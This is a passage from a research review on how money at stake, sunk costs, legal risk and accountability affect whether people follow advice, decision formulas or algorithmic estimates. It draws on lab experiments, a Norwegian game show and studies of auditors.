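A fee normally takes money from the client and gives it to the advisor. In *Ignoring Good Advice*, Ronayne and Sgroi (2018) studied only the effect of the advisor's gain. Their 1,503 participants guessed ten coin tosses and worked on ten puzzles from a visual IQ test. Participants then saw their own score next to that of an advisor, a high-scoring earlier participant, and chose whose answers to submit for a possible bonus. Someone with four correct guesses could raise the chance of winning from 40% to 70% by submitting the guesses of an advisor who had seven correct.

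People knew both scores, so they had no reason to wonder whether the advice was good, but they still kept their own lower-scoring answers about 25% of the time. Fewer than 3% made the opposite mistake of switching when the advisor had the lower score.

Ignoring good advice cost participants almost nothing. Only ten of them were drawn for the 50-cent bonus, so raising the chance of winning from 40% to 70% was worth about a tenth of a cent on average. People ignored good advice less often when it would have improved their chances more. The 25% may therefore be a poor estimate of how often people would turn down good advice that was worth real money to them.

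Participants who learned that the advisor had received $100 instead of 50 cents followed good advice 5.5 percentage points less often. The pay could not indicate quality, because participants knew the scores and the advisors had not known about the $100 when they did the tasks. In another version, the advisor earned an extra 25 cents for each person who followed the advice. This made no detectable difference, so wanting to keep money from the advisor doesn't explain the effect either.

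Ronayne and Sgroi attribute the effect to envy, which they measured with a questionnaire. When the advisor had earned only 50 cents, participants who were more envious were more likely to follow an advisor who had done better on the puzzles, perhaps because they wanted to catch up. Their model predicts that the least envious participants would follow good advice 71% of the time and the most envious 93%. When the advisor had earned $100, more envious participants were no longer more likely to follow good advice.

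This result doesn't contradict Gino's, because the participants did not pay the $100 themselves. But it does mean that a large consultancy fee could have opposite effects on whether the client uses the advice. The client may want to avoid wasting the money but also resent the consultant for earning it.

Sunk costs can also make people less likely to take advice. Ronayne and Sgroi found that people who scored high on a scale of susceptibility to the sunk-cost fallacy took good advice less often. The predicted gap between the most and least susceptible was 21 percentage points for the coin tosses and 16 for the puzzles. They suggest that people who have put effort into their own answers don't want to waste it. Judges who have made a first estimate have always put in some effort, whereas a fee for the advice would make them more likely to take it.

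There are reasons to doubt this account. The gap was larger for the coin tosses, although guessing heads or tails takes hardly any effort. There is also only weak earlier evidence that wasted effort affects people as wasted money does. *Sunk‐Cost Effects on Purely Behavioral Investments* (Cunha and Caldieraro, 2009) reported such an effect, but Otto failed to reproduce it in three attempts the following year.

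All the advisors in these experiments were people, and in Gino's experiments the person who paid for the advice also had to answer the questions. In organisations, the person who pays and the person who uses the advice are often different. An official who consults an AI forecasting system under the ministry's licence has spent nothing, and one more forecast may cost the ministry nothing either. If sunk costs explain the effect, whoever signed the contract should feel most of the pressure to use the forecast. But anyone who knows what the system cost could feel that pressure if people take price as a sign of quality.

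## A television game show with a month's salary at stake

In most of the experiments described so far, people could earn at most a few dollars by using advice well. Contestants on *Alle mot 1* ("All against 1"), a game show on Norwegian public television, play for up to NOK 100,000, or about $10,000. The show follows almost the same steps as a judge-advisor experiment, so Løhre and Halkjelsvik could calculate the weight of advice from its subtitles and recordings. They covered five seasons, from 2018 to 2022, in which 49 contestants made 382 estimates and received advice on 147 of them.

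### How the show works

In each episode, one contestant plays against the viewers. Both sides guess the results of odd experiments, such as how far a cow walks in 24 hours or how long a skateboarder takes to get down a bobsleigh track in summer. Banijay's *All Against 1*, the format owner's description of the show, also mentions the top speed of a caravan dropped from 50 metres. Both sides have 30 seconds to answer, and the viewers' average counts as "Norway's" answer. Whoever is closer wins the money for that round.

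In the last three seasons, the first seven rounds were worth between NOK 5,000 and NOK 30,000 each. The contestant and Norway collect their winnings in separate pots. An eighth round decides whether the contestant takes home their own pot or a randomly drawn viewer gets Norway's. The average contestant had NOK 46,490 at stake in the final round, close to the median monthly income in Norway.

After giving a first estimate, contestants can ask for advice and then change their answer. They can ask two or three friends or relatives, two or three celebrities in the studio, or the show's app, which gives the average answer from players in their hometown. They can use each source only once per episode. The advisors settle on their answers before they hear the contestant's, as they would in a laboratory experiment.

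On average, contestants gave advice a weight of 0.58, compared with about 0.39 in the laboratory. They adopted the advice completely 22% of the time and ignored it 12% of the time. In the laboratory studies that Løhre and Halkjelsvik use for comparison, people adopted advice 2% to 13% of the time and ignored it 25% to 60%. So the contestants showed no sign of egocentric discounting, but the show differs from a laboratory in many ways besides the money.

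### Asking for advice and using it

Stakes could affect two separate decisions. People first decide whether to seek advice, and once they have it, they decide how much weight to give it. Most laboratory experiments give everyone advice and therefore only measure the weighting. On the show, contestants make both decisions, and the stakes had a very clear relationship with the first. These are the figures for the 39 contestants in the four seasons with eight rounds:

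| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for advice | 0% | 3% | 10% | 38% | 26% | 54% | 85% | 85% |

Each additional NOK 1,000 at stake raised the chance of asking for advice by about two percentage points. Harder questions don't explain this, because first estimates were off by 21% of the scale in the first three rounds and by 20% in the last three.

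Every contestant used all three sources of advice (49 × 3 = 147), so the stakes could affect when they asked but not how often. If advice raises the chance of winning any round by ten percentage points, it is worth NOK 500 in a round for NOK 5,000, NOK 3,000 in a round for NOK 30,000, and over NOK 4,600 in the average final. Contestants who realise this will save their advice for the end even if their opinion of it hasn't changed. An official who can consult an AI system at any time doesn't have to ration it, so the show is poor evidence on whether higher stakes would make the official consult it more often.

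The second decision showed no relationship with the stakes. Løhre and Halkjelsvik could calculate the weight of advice for 39 contestants who took advice in the final, and its correlation with the money at stake was 0.001. Taken at face value, this result means that contestants playing for NOK 90,000 used advice no more than those playing for NOK 3,000.

However, 39 cases are too few to rule out a sizeable correlation in either direction. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true correlations that fit the data, runs from −0.31 to 0.32. The weights in the final had a standard deviation of 0.35, and the pots had one of about NOK 22,300. At the top of the interval, a contestant with NOK 69,000 at stake would give advice about 0.22 more weight than one with NOK 24,000, and at the bottom about 0.22 less. Either difference would be larger than the 0.16 gap in weight that *A meta-analysis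 of the weight of advice in decision-making* reports between advisors presented as high and low in quality.

A more modest true correlation of 0.2 would have had less than a one in four chance of being statistically significant. For an 80% chance, Løhre and Halkjelsvik would have needed about 194 finals with advice. At the current rate of about eight per season, that would take roughly 25 seasons.

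The size of the pot was also not random. Contestants with a lot of money in the final had won more rounds, which may have made them more confident in their own estimates and hidden an effect of the stakes. There is some evidence that the same contestants gave advice less weight when they had won more of their earlier rounds without help. When the share of rounds won rose by 50 percentage points, the weight fell by about 0.5, which is implausibly large. The result was only just significant (p = .044), and an analysis that also included differences between contestants found no such relationship.

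The best weight to give advice doesn't depend on the prize money, so contestants who weighed advice perfectly would give equally good advice the same weight for NOK 3,000 as for NOK 90,000. Contestants who were indifferent to the stakes would do the same, so even a correlation of exactly zero would not show that contestants were careless. A weight that rose with the prize would suggest that people rely on advice more when they have more to lose.

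### Rival explanations for the high weight

High stakes may be why contestants gave advice a weight of 0.58, but Løhre and Halkjelsvik discuss several other possible reasons and say they can't tell which of them matter.

The most convincing explanation is that the questions were so uncertain. Nobody is an expert on how many balloons a radio-controlled car can pop in 90 seconds. People generally take more advice on uncertain questions, and the Dutch students who estimated coffee sales gave advice similar weight without any bonus. A weight of 0.58 is therefore about normal for questions like these, and the high stakes aren't needed to explain it.

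Løhre and Halkjelsvik support this explanation with a 2007 paper by Gino and Don Moore, which reported weights on advice of about 0.4 for easy tasks and a little over 0.5 for difficult ones. That paper is weak support, because Moore writes on the Many Co-Authors page *Effects Of Task Difficulty On Use Of Advice* that he never had access to the raw data, that a replication failed to confirm the results, and that he is unsure what to think of the paper's claims.

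Contestants also asked for the advice, whereas participants in experiments often get it whether they want it or not. *The contextual effects of advice solicitation on advice outcomes*, which combines a survey with a study of hypothetical scenarios, found that people considered unsolicited advice less useful and were less likely to act on it. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Tainted suggestions* (2021) reports that people distrust unsolicited advice at work even when it comes from a friend.

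To test this explanation, Løhre and Halkjelsvik compared early and late rounds. Early on, contestants could ask for advice when they felt they needed it. By the final, 40 of the 49 had one source left and had to use it then or forfeit it. If need had raised the weight on advice, the weight should have been higher in the early rounds, but it was 0.54 in rounds one to five and 0.59 in the final. But the stakes rose over the same rounds, so need could have raised the weight early and money could have raised it late, leaving little difference between the two. Even contestants who had to use their last source in the final asked for the advice themselves, unlike most people in a laboratory.

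Another difference is that the friends and celebrities are in the studio and usually explain their estimates. Yaniv attributes egocentric discounting to people not knowing the advisor's reasons, so an explanation might reduce it. Contestants may also feel that it would be rude to reject a friend's help in public. If either idea is right, the hometown average should get less weight than the other two sources, because it comes without reasons and rejecting it offends no one. It got a weight of 0.61, compared with 0.63 for celebrities and 0.53 for friends and family. These differences were well within chance, though with 38 weights per source, only a large difference would have been detectable.

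The size of the audience may also have affected how contestants used advice. In the fifth season, an average of 663,000 people watched each contestant accept or reject the advice. A contestant who adopts someone else's number shares the blame if it is wrong, and Løhre and Halkjelsvik suggest this may be why so many contestants adopted advice completely. But the audience can't explain why contestants saved their advice for later rounds, because people were watching from the start.

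The rules of the game also give contestants a reason unrelated to accuracy to move towards the crowd. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 100, Norway's answer is 60 and the contestant's is 40. The contestant wins if the true answer is below 50, but moving to 58 would raise that limit to 59. Contestants don't know Norway's answer, but the hometown average is a good guess at it, and the two were identical in 16 of 49 cases. But even moving 95% of the way to the advice every time would have widened the winning range by only 1.5% of the scale.

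### Why the advice hardly helped

Løhre and Halkjelsvik calculated how contestants would have done if they had treated all advice the same way. The errors below are percentages of the answer scale and cover only the estimates on which contestants had advice. The winnings cover the whole game.

| Use of advice | Average error | Rounds won | Tied | Lost | Average winnings (NOK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
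| What contestants really did | 22% | 58 | 13 | 76 | 21,000 |
| Always ignoring it | 22% | 59 | 5 | 83 | 19,600 |
| Always adopting it | 22% | 54 | 25 | 68 | 22,200 |
| Always averaging | 21% | 61 | 3 | 83 | 20,000 |

The differences in winnings are far too small to distinguish from chance, because the confidence interval for each figure is about NOK 15,000 wide. Contestants sometimes showed a lot of regret about taking or rejecting advice, although on average the choice made almost no difference to what they won.

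The advice didn't help because contestants and advisors usually erred in the same direction. Both were too high in 71 cases and both were too low in 46, about 80% of the total. If the true answer is 50, the contestant says 70 and the advisor says 80, any compromise is off by 20 to 30. A compromise can be more accurate than both estimates only when they fall on opposite sides of the truth. When they fall on the same side, advice helps only if the advisor is closer, and the advisors on the show were no more accurate than the contestants. Even the hometown average, which usually combines hundreds or thousands of answers, was no more accurate, because averaging doesn't remove errors that everybody shares.

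The contestants relied heavily on advice, but the table shows no sign that they knew when to follow it. Someone who can tell good advice from bad should do better than any fixed rule, yet the contestants' actual answers were no more accurate than the fixed rules would have been.

It was hard for contestants to be selective here because they had little to go on when deciding which of two guesses was better. The estimates did contain some information, as their correlations with the true answers were between 0.27 and 0.39. High stakes might still make people more selective on questions where they can check an advisor's reasoning.

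### A month's income for a correct answer

The show had no comparison group playing for small sums, so we can't tell from it how the stakes affected contestants' behaviour. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, varied the stakes at random, though without any advisors. They ran their experiment in Nairobi, where a bonus that is large relative to local incomes costs researchers less. The 1,236 participants, students at the University of Nairobi, first answered two questions without a bonus. They then answered two questions of a different type and earned a bonus if they got a randomly chosen one of these right. The bonus was 130 shillings (about $1.30) in some sessions and 13,000 shillings (about $130), slightly more than the median participant's monthly income, in others.

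The questions came from research on common errors in reasoning. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 shillings, but the correct answer is 5. Another question was how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer when only 1% of women her age have it. The answer is about 8%, much lower than most people think. Another was which cards one must turn over to check whether a rule holds.

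The students took the large bonus seriously. They spent 39% longer on each question than those who could earn the small one, while the small bonus made no difference compared with no bonus at all. But their answers were hardly any better:

| Type of question | Extra time with the large bonus | Correct with the small bonus | Change with the large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trick questions such as the bat and ball | 35% | 38% | +10 points |
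| Probabilities, given as percentages | 47% | 11% | −3 points |
| Probabilities, given as numbers of people | 52% | 25% | +8 points |
| Card rule about colours and numbers | 30% | 19% | −5 points |
| Card rule about the drinking age | 28% | 59% | +3 points |

Only the improvement on the trick questions was statistically significant. This experiment was much larger than the game-show study, so its null results are more informative. On the two most abstract types of question, Enke and colleagues can rule out improvements of more than three or four percentage points. Their estimates for the more familiar versions are less precise, so improvements of 14 to 18 points remain possible.

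They also tested anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it, which is the closest their experiment came to advice. Students used their phone number and year of birth to generate a number that was either about 20 or about 80. They then judged whether a quantity, such as the minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, was more or less than that number, and gave an exact estimate. Each additional point on the arbitrary number raised the estimate by 0.49 with the small bonus and by 0.51 with the large one. Students with the high number therefore gave estimates about 30 points higher than students with the low number, whichever bonus they could earn.

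An arbitrary number is like advice that deserves a weight of 0, and the prospect of a month's income didn't help the students ignore it. Judges in a judge-advisor experiment may still be able to resist bad advice. They have already committed to their own estimate when they see the advice, and they know it is someone's attempt at the answer, so they have reason to ask how good it is.

Enke and colleagues think the students mostly lacked the right way of looking at the problem, which more effort doesn't easily supply. Across all the tasks, spending an extra minute on a question was associated with only about a one-percentage-point higher chance of answering correctly. The trick questions are an exception because anyone who stops to check the tempting answer can see that it is wrong. For example, if the ball costs 10 shillings, the bat costs 110, and together they cost 120. Someone who doesn't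 know how to combine the numbers in the probability questions can't check an answer this way. Similarly, in conformity experiments by Baron, Vandello and Brunsman, higher pay helped people resist a wrong majority only on the easy task.

Even specialists expected the bonuses to help more than they did. Enke and colleagues asked 68 people with training in experimental economics, including 45 researchers, to predict the results. On average, they expected the small bonus to improve performance by about 25% and the large one by about another 25%.

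With about a month's income at stake, the students thought for longer and the contestants saved their advice for the rounds that mattered most, which were both easy changes to make. Accuracy hardly changed in either study, except on the trick questions. The contestants' first estimates were about as far off late in the game as they had been at the start, when much less money was at stake. Trying harder was not enough in either study, though for different reasons, since the students' questions had answers that could be worked out and the contestants' mostly didn't.

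Neither study shows whether very high stakes change the weight people give to advice. Testing this would take a judge-advisor experiment with bonuses assigned at random. Løhre and Halkjelsvik doubt that laboratories can match the show's prizes, but the experiment in Nairobi came close relative to participants' income. Its 600 high-stakes participants received about $23,000 in total. With the same bonuses and a mixture of good and bad advice, researchers could test whether people with a month's income at stake give more weight to the good advice alone or to all of it.

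## Auditors and others who override a good formula when more depends on the answer

The contestants on *Alle mot 1* had little information to help them choose between their own guess and someone else's. But people who use a formula with a known track record can work out what they lose by overriding it. In two well-known experiments, people with such a formula did worse when they could earn money for correct answers. Many writers have repeated this finding, but a newer experiment contradicts it, and auditors who fear a lawsuit seem to rely more on their decision aids.

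An employer's formula can be as simple as adding up a test score, a school grade and an interview rating, then hiring whoever has the highest total. Neumann, Hengeveld and colleagues (2022), in *Education Increases Decision-rule Use*, explain why such a rule usually predicts better than a person who looks at the same information. The rule gives each item the same weight every time, while people change the weights from case to case without noticing. Using a rule can make predictions of people's performance 50% more accurate.

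Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The effects of financial incentives in experiments*, cite a review of nearly a hundred field studies in which experts in areas such as law, medicine and graduate admissions often predicted worse than simple formulas. Yet hiring managers and admissions officers rarely use such formulas. Neumann and colleagues think this is partly because people value their autonomy and professional status, and partly because they believe they can tell when a formula is wrong.

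### Predicting honours from grades

In *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) showed people the grades of 20 students and asked which had won honours. They also gave them a formula that was right 70% of the time, told them so, and warned them that it was hard to beat. Some participants earned nothing for correct answers, some earned 10 cents for each one, and some competed for a small prize for the best score among 16 people.

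The unpaid participants generally used the formula, while the paid ones tended to abandon it. In their summary of the experiment, Camerer and Hogarth report that the unpaid participants got 66% right and the paid ones 63%. For the control group alone, they report 70% without pay, 64% with 10 cents per answer and 66% with the prize. In both sets of figures, no group did better than the formula alone would have.

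The loss was small. Someone who followed the formula throughout would get about 14 of the 20 students right and earn $1.40, while someone who scored 64% got about 13 right. The result became famous because people with more reason to be accurate were less accurate.

Arkes and colleagues also told some people that the formula predicted better than human judgment, and told others that human judgment was as good or better. The first group used the formula more and scored higher. But according to Neumann and colleagues, payment lowered accuracy even among people who knew that the formula was better.

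### When overriding a formula pays

Suppose a formula answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. Someone follows it on 70 questions and overrides it on the other 30, and 40% of the overrides are correct. This lowers the score from 70 to 64, because the overrides fix 12 wrong answers and spoil 18 right ones. The score falls even though the person spotted the formula's errors better than random picking would, which would have been right 30% of the time.

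On a yes-or-no question, an override is correct exactly when the formula is wrong. If 12 of someone's 30 overrides are correct, the formula was right on the other 18, so the person got six fewer answers right than the formula would have.

| Share of the 30 overrides that are correct | Answers gained | Answers lost | Final score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 21 | 58 |
| 40% | 12 | 18 | 64 |
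| 50% | 15 | 15 | 70 |
| 60% | 18 | 12 | 76 |

Someone who overrode the formula on 30 random questions would be correct on about 30% of them. The person in the example is therefore noticeably better than chance at spotting the formula's mistakes, but still does worse than if they had always followed it, because overriding improves accuracy only when more than half of the overrides are correct.

The more accurate the formula, the harder it is to improve on by overriding it. If it is right 90% of the time, random overrides are correct 10% of the time, so a person must pick out its errors at more than five times the chance rate to do better. Each random override also does more harm, lowering the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 10%, compared with a drop from 70% to 30% for the weaker formula.

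By the same arithmetic, the paid participants in the honours experiment could have ended up at 64% by overriding the formula in only three cases out of 20, if they chose those cases no better than at random.

### Bond ratings with and without an aid

Ashton (1990), in *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings*, tested whether the same thing happens to auditors. They had to work out which of four ratings a company's bonds had received, using three numerical measures of its financial performance. Some of them also had a decision aid, a score that pointed to a rating. In some groups, the two best performers out of 51 each won a prize worth about $121 in 1997 money. Camerer and Hogarth give these results:

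| Group | Average number of correct ratings | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| No aid, no prize | 4.64 | 3.57 |
| No aid, prize | 5.58 | 1.74 |
| Aid, no prize | 6.38 | 1.85 |
| Aid, prize | 6.04 | 3.35 |

Without the aid, the prize helped, as did feedback, which raised the average to 5.55, and having to justify the ratings in writing, which raised it to 5.31. The aid alone helped more than any of these. But adding the prize to the aid lowered the average slightly, and the scores of auditors with both varied almost as much as those of auditors with neither.

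The drop from 6.38 to 6.04 is weak evidence that the prize did harm. Even if there were 51 people in each group, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 0.32, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of 0.34. The gain from the prize among auditors without the aid, 0.94, is about three times its standard error. The experiment is fairly good evidence that a prize which helps unaided auditors doesn't help those who already have a good aid.

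The form of the prize may also matter. In a contest, it makes sense to override a good formula even if that lowers one's expected score. Suppose 16 people compete for one prize and the other 15 all follow a formula that is right 70% of the time. Someone who also follows it ties with everyone else and has a 1 in 16 chance, about 6%, of winning a random draw to break the tie. Someone who overrides it on a single question beats everyone if the override is correct, which happens 30% of the time.

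Ashton's contest also rewarded auditors for standing out, which would explain why the prize spread out the scores of those with the aid. But that incentive can't explain the result of Arkes and colleagues. Their participants who earned 10 cents per answer had no reason to differ from anyone else, yet they scored no better than those who competed for the prize.

### A newer experiment with the opposite result

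Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments that varied how much participants could earn. Most often, money made no difference to average performance. It hurt performance in only a few tasks, all involving judgments or decisions. Camerer and Hogarth warned that many of these harmful results were likely to be controversial and suggested that researchers start by trying to replicate them.

Neumann and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to such a replication. Their 171 participants, mostly Dutch students, predicted the first-year grades of 20 psychology applicants, and of another 20 a month later. For each applicant, they saw the high school average, admission test score and personal statement. They also saw the prediction of a formula based on the school average and the test score. After every prediction, they learned the applicant's real grade.

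The experiment varied both payment and knowledge. Some participants could earn up to €5 in total, depending on how close their predictions came. Some watched a ten-minute video on why rules predict better than people and why adjusting a rule's predictions usually makes them worse. Neumann and colleagues expected payment to make people use the formula less if they had not seen the video and more if they had.

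Instead, participants who could earn money stayed slightly closer to the formula, whether or not they had seen the video. The effect was only just significant (p = .041), and Neumann and colleagues say they have no good explanation for it.

Staying closer to the formula did not make the paid participants good at ranking applicants, which is what matters for admissions. Across all the applicants, the formula's predictions had a correlation of about 0.50 with the real grades. The participants' own predictions always fell short of the formula:

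| Group | Shortfall in correlation compared with the formula |
|---|---|
| Neither video nor payment | 0.19 |
| Payment only | 0.19 |
| Video only | 0.16 |
| Video and payment | 0.10 |

Payment alone therefore made no difference on this measure. Participants who had both the video and the payment did better than those who had neither or only the payment. Payment may help once people know what to do, but participants who had both didn't do significantly better than those who had only seen the video.

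The video had a clearer effect than money. It brought people's predictions closer to the formula's in both sessions, but made them more accurate only in the first. Even then, people still adjusted the formula's predictions considerably, right after hearing that such adjustments make predictions worse.

The evidence that payment drives people away from good formulas is weak, because the harm in Ashton's experiment could be due to chance and the newest of the three experiments had a result in the opposite direction. Paying people for accuracy did not get them to beat the formula in any of the three.

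### Looking for a strategy that never fails

If paid participants do abandon good formulas, one explanation is that they are trying to do better than 70% accuracy. A participant who doesn't care much about the result can accept being wrong about three students in ten, but one who wants to earn as much as possible may see each mistake as a sign that the method needs changing and try a different one on the next student. In a task with a lot of chance in it, some mistakes are unavoidable and aren't evidence about the quality of the method.

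An experiment published in 1991 by Hogarth and three colleagues, which Camerer and Hogarth also describe, fits this explanation. People learned by trial and error to predict an outcome from two clues. They had no formula, and the outcome depended partly on chance. When the scoring was lenient about errors, people paid for their points scored 358 on average, compared with 288 for those who were not. When the scoring punished errors harshly, the paid group did slightly worse, 301 compared with 319. Camerer and Hogarth attribute this to the harsh penalties making paid people experiment more.

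Extra effort helps when a task requires only that people try harder. In another experiment in the review, by Libby and Lipe, people studied 28 controls that an auditor might look for, such as a rule about keeping spoiled cheques. Those paid for each item they remembered recalled an average of 12.0, compared with 9.8 for those on a flat fee, and worked about three minutes longer. When people have a good formula, extra effort can do little except lead them to override it.

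However, people don't always respond to higher stakes by looking for a perfect strategy. In a classic type of experiment, participants bet repeatedly on which of two lights will come on. If the red light comes on at random 60% of the time, someone who always bets on red wins 60% of the bets. People tend to switch back and forth instead, and someone who bets on red 60% of the time wins only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

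Higher stakes made people follow a rule more often, however, in an experiment by Siegel, Siegel and Andrews, where people bet on which of two lights would come on. Always betting on the likelier light is, like the formula for honours, often wrong but impossible to beat. People chose that light 70% of the time without payment, 77% when they earned money for correct bets, and 93% when they also lost money for wrong ones.

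The difference probably arises because the lights give people nothing to reason about. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that people switch mainly because the task is boring, and that money persuades them to put up with the boredom. But someone looking at a student's grades might notice excellent marks in the hardest subject and feel sure that the formula has missed something.

### Fear of an avoidable error

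People may also override a formula to avoid regret. A participant who notices those excellent marks, follows the formula anyway and turns out to be wrong will feel that the error was avoidable, which makes it harder to accept than one nobody could have foreseen. People may want to avoid this regret more when they have more money to lose.

But this explanation can predict either behaviour, because overriding the formula and being wrong is also an avoidable error, and perhaps a more embarrassing one. Which error people fear more probably depends on the situation.

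Friedman ran an experiment on the Monty Hall game, in which the best strategy is always to switch doors. People switched 49% of the time when a win paid 40 cents and a loss still paid 10 cents, and 44% of the time when a win paid $1 and a loss cost them 50 cents. They may have been afraid of giving up a winning door, but the experiment measured only their choices, so it can't show this.

### Information the formula doesn't have

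Overriding a formula can also be right. Suppose a decision aid rates a company as healthy based on last year's accounts, but the auditor has just learned that the company lost its largest customer. The auditor should take this into account because the aid can't. If higher stakes make auditors look harder for such facts, more overriding could lead to better decisions.

This can't be what happened in the honours experiment. Neumann and colleagues learned from Arkes that the researchers had simulated the data and that any information outside the formula was random, so no participant could have known anything useful that the formula lacked.

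Participants in the Dutch experiment did have extra information, the applicants' personal statements. But a separate study of the same applicants found that ratings of the statements added nothing to predictions based on the school average and the test. Ashton's experiment is less clear-cut. The auditors saw only three figures for each company, so they had little chance to use private knowledge, but they could have drawn on general experience of bond ratings.

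Neumann and colleagues point out that an experiment with simulated data in which nobody can beat the formula does not show how well people do when they can. Real auditors visit the client, talk to its managers and read its contracts, so they often know things that an aid doesn't. If the choice is between yes and no, overriding the aid improves their accuracy only when more than half of their overrides are correct. Neumann and colleagues cite several studies in which departing from a rule reduced accuracy, including one by Guay and Parent on risk scores for reoffending.

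### Auditors who fear a lawsuit

So far, the stakes have been small rewards for accuracy. Auditors face higher stakes because they can be blamed for a bad audit. In *The effects of control risk and litigation risk on decision aid reliance*, Gomaa, Hunton and Rose (2008) gave 118 audit practitioners a decision aid and varied litigation risk (the danger that someone will sue the auditor) and control risk (the danger that the client's own checks will miss errors in its accounts). The practitioners relied on the aid more when either risk was high.

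This is the opposite of what Arkes and colleagues found, and the law may help to explain it. In *The effect of using diagnostic decision aids for analytical procedures*, American court judges assessed auditors' responsibility in a case of alleged audit failure. The researchers thought courts may treat a firm's own aid as a sign of what a normal auditor would do. They therefore expected judges to hold auditors less liable when they had fully used an aid than when they had none, and more liable when they had an aid but had not fully used it.

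If auditors think that courts work this way, they have a reason to follow the aid even when they believe it is wrong. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 60% chance that the aid is wrong about a client, and the only alternative is to do the opposite. Overriding the aid is then more likely to be right. But suppose a wrong decision brings 1 unit of blame if the auditor followed the aid and 2 units if the auditor overrode it. The auditor can expect 0.6 units of blame from following the aid (0.6 × 1) and 0.8 from overriding it (0.4 × 2), so an auditor who only wants to avoid blame will follow it.

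An audit firm's procedures can have the same effect. *The effect of justification type on agreement with a decision aid* (2001) distinguishes between having to justify every judgment and having to justify only those that disagree with the aid. In a firm that requires justification only for disagreement, agreeing with the aid saves work even when the aid is wrong.

Gomaa and colleagues warn that legal and regulatory pressure could lead to a "check list" mentality, in which auditors give up their own judgment for the sake of compliance. Their main result can't show whether this happened, because it does not separate cases in which the aid was right from cases in which it was wrong.

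### Algorithms in decisions that others will check

The aids in these experiments were simple formulas and scores. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, 2023) examines how people use estimates from a more modern algorithm. It distinguishes operating decisions, such as whether to sell a building, from reporting decisions, such as what value to state for it in the accounts. Outsiders check reported figures, so people making reporting decisions should expect to have to justify them.

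The researchers asked 410 people recruited online to imagine that they owned a certain house and to estimate its value from photographs, a description and the prices of similar houses. Half of them were deciding whether to sell it. The others had to state its value on an application for a business loan. They then received an estimate from either an estate agent or an algorithm on a property website, and could revise their own. Some also learned that 90% of the advisor's estimates were within $5,000 of the sale price. These were the average weights of advice:

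| Decision and advisor | Accuracy not mentioned | 90% accuracy mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Selling, algorithm | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Selling, both advisors together | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Loan application, algorithm | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Loan application, estate agent | 0.58 | 0.79 |

When people knew nothing about the algorithm's accuracy, they gave it much more weight on the loan application than when deciding whether to sell. Aghazadeh and colleagues had not predicted this. They suspect that people turn to an algorithm because it looks objective, which is useful when someone else will check the figure.

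In a further test, another 101 people chose between the two advisors for the loan application. Among those told to give an accurate estimate, 63% preferred the estate agent, while 54% of those told to give an objective one preferred the algorithm. The participants thought people were more prone to bias and algorithms more prone to error. Some were apparently willing to use a source they thought less reliable because it would look more impartial, although the evidence for this is weak with so few people.

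On the loan application, hearing about the 90% accuracy raised the weight people gave the estate agent by 0.21 but did not raise the weight they gave the algorithm. Aghazadeh and colleagues had predicted this difference. They reasoned that people who must justify a figure examine the advisor more critically, and that they forgive errors in a person more easily than in an algorithm, so hearing about 90% accuracy reminds them that the algorithm is sometimes wrong. The weight on the algorithm was already high, but the estate agent's 0.79 shows that there was room for it to rise.

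If people were scrutinizing the advice more closely, they still did not give it the right weight. Errors that follow a bell curve and stay within $5,000 in 90% of cases have a standard deviation of about $3,000. An amateur's errors might well have a standard deviation of $20,000. People who believed the stated accuracy should then have adopted the estimate almost completely, with a weight of about 0.98, whether it came from the algorithm or the agent.

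The participants had reasons not to follow the advice, however. It was always 6% below their own estimate, and a homeowner who wants a loan or a good price would prefer a higher figure. The advice also depended only on the participant's first estimate and not on the house itself, so the experiment can show how much people rely on an algorithm, but not whether they rely on it at the right times.

The pressure was mild as well. Participants received a flat $1, and no loan officer saw their figures. On a scale from 1 to 7, those with the loan application rated their concern about having to justify their use of the advice at 3.8, compared with 3.4 for those deciding whether to sell. The statistical evidence is moderate. The test of the main prediction gives p = .02, but Aghazadeh and colleagues used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided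 test would give a p-value just under .05.

### Auditors and AI

Professional auditors seem more wary of algorithms than these homeowners were. Summarising earlier experiments on financial reporting, Aghazadeh and colleagues write that people generally give less weight to an algorithm's advice than to a person's, especially when the risk of an inspection is high or when they feel they lack digital skills. In an experiment by Commerford, Dennis, Joe and Ulla, auditors heard second-hand about errors that specialists had made, and then discounted evidence from an AI system more heavily than evidence from a human specialist.

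Auditors rely more on a decision aid when they fear a lawsuit and less on an algorithm when they fear an inspection, and the reason may be that they choose what is easiest to defend. An auditor can show a court that they followed the firm's standard procedure. An inspector may ask why an estimate is reasonable, and "the AI system produced it" is a poor answer from someone who can't explain how the system works. If this is right, auditors' reliance on AI under pressure would depend less on its accuracy than on whether their firm has made it part of the standard procedure. However, the experiments involved different tools and tasks, so this is only a guess at why their results differ.

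Audit firms could learn more from their own records by counting how often their auditors overrode the AI system, and how often they were correct, on yes-or-no questions whose answers later became known, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. If fewer than half of the overrides were correct, the auditors would have done better to follow the system in all those cases. A firm could also compare clients with high and low litigation risk. If auditors overrode the system less often for the high-risk clients and the share of correct overrides stayed the same, they were more cautious with those clients but no better at spotting the system's errors.

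## Three ways of coping with having to justify a view

The auditors who relied more on a decision aid when they feared a lawsuit could guess what a court would accept. People who must justify a decision often know much less about their audience, and sometimes they have already told it what they think. The psychologist Philip Tetlock argued that the effect of accountability depends largely on whether people know the audience's views and whether they have already committed themselves to a position.

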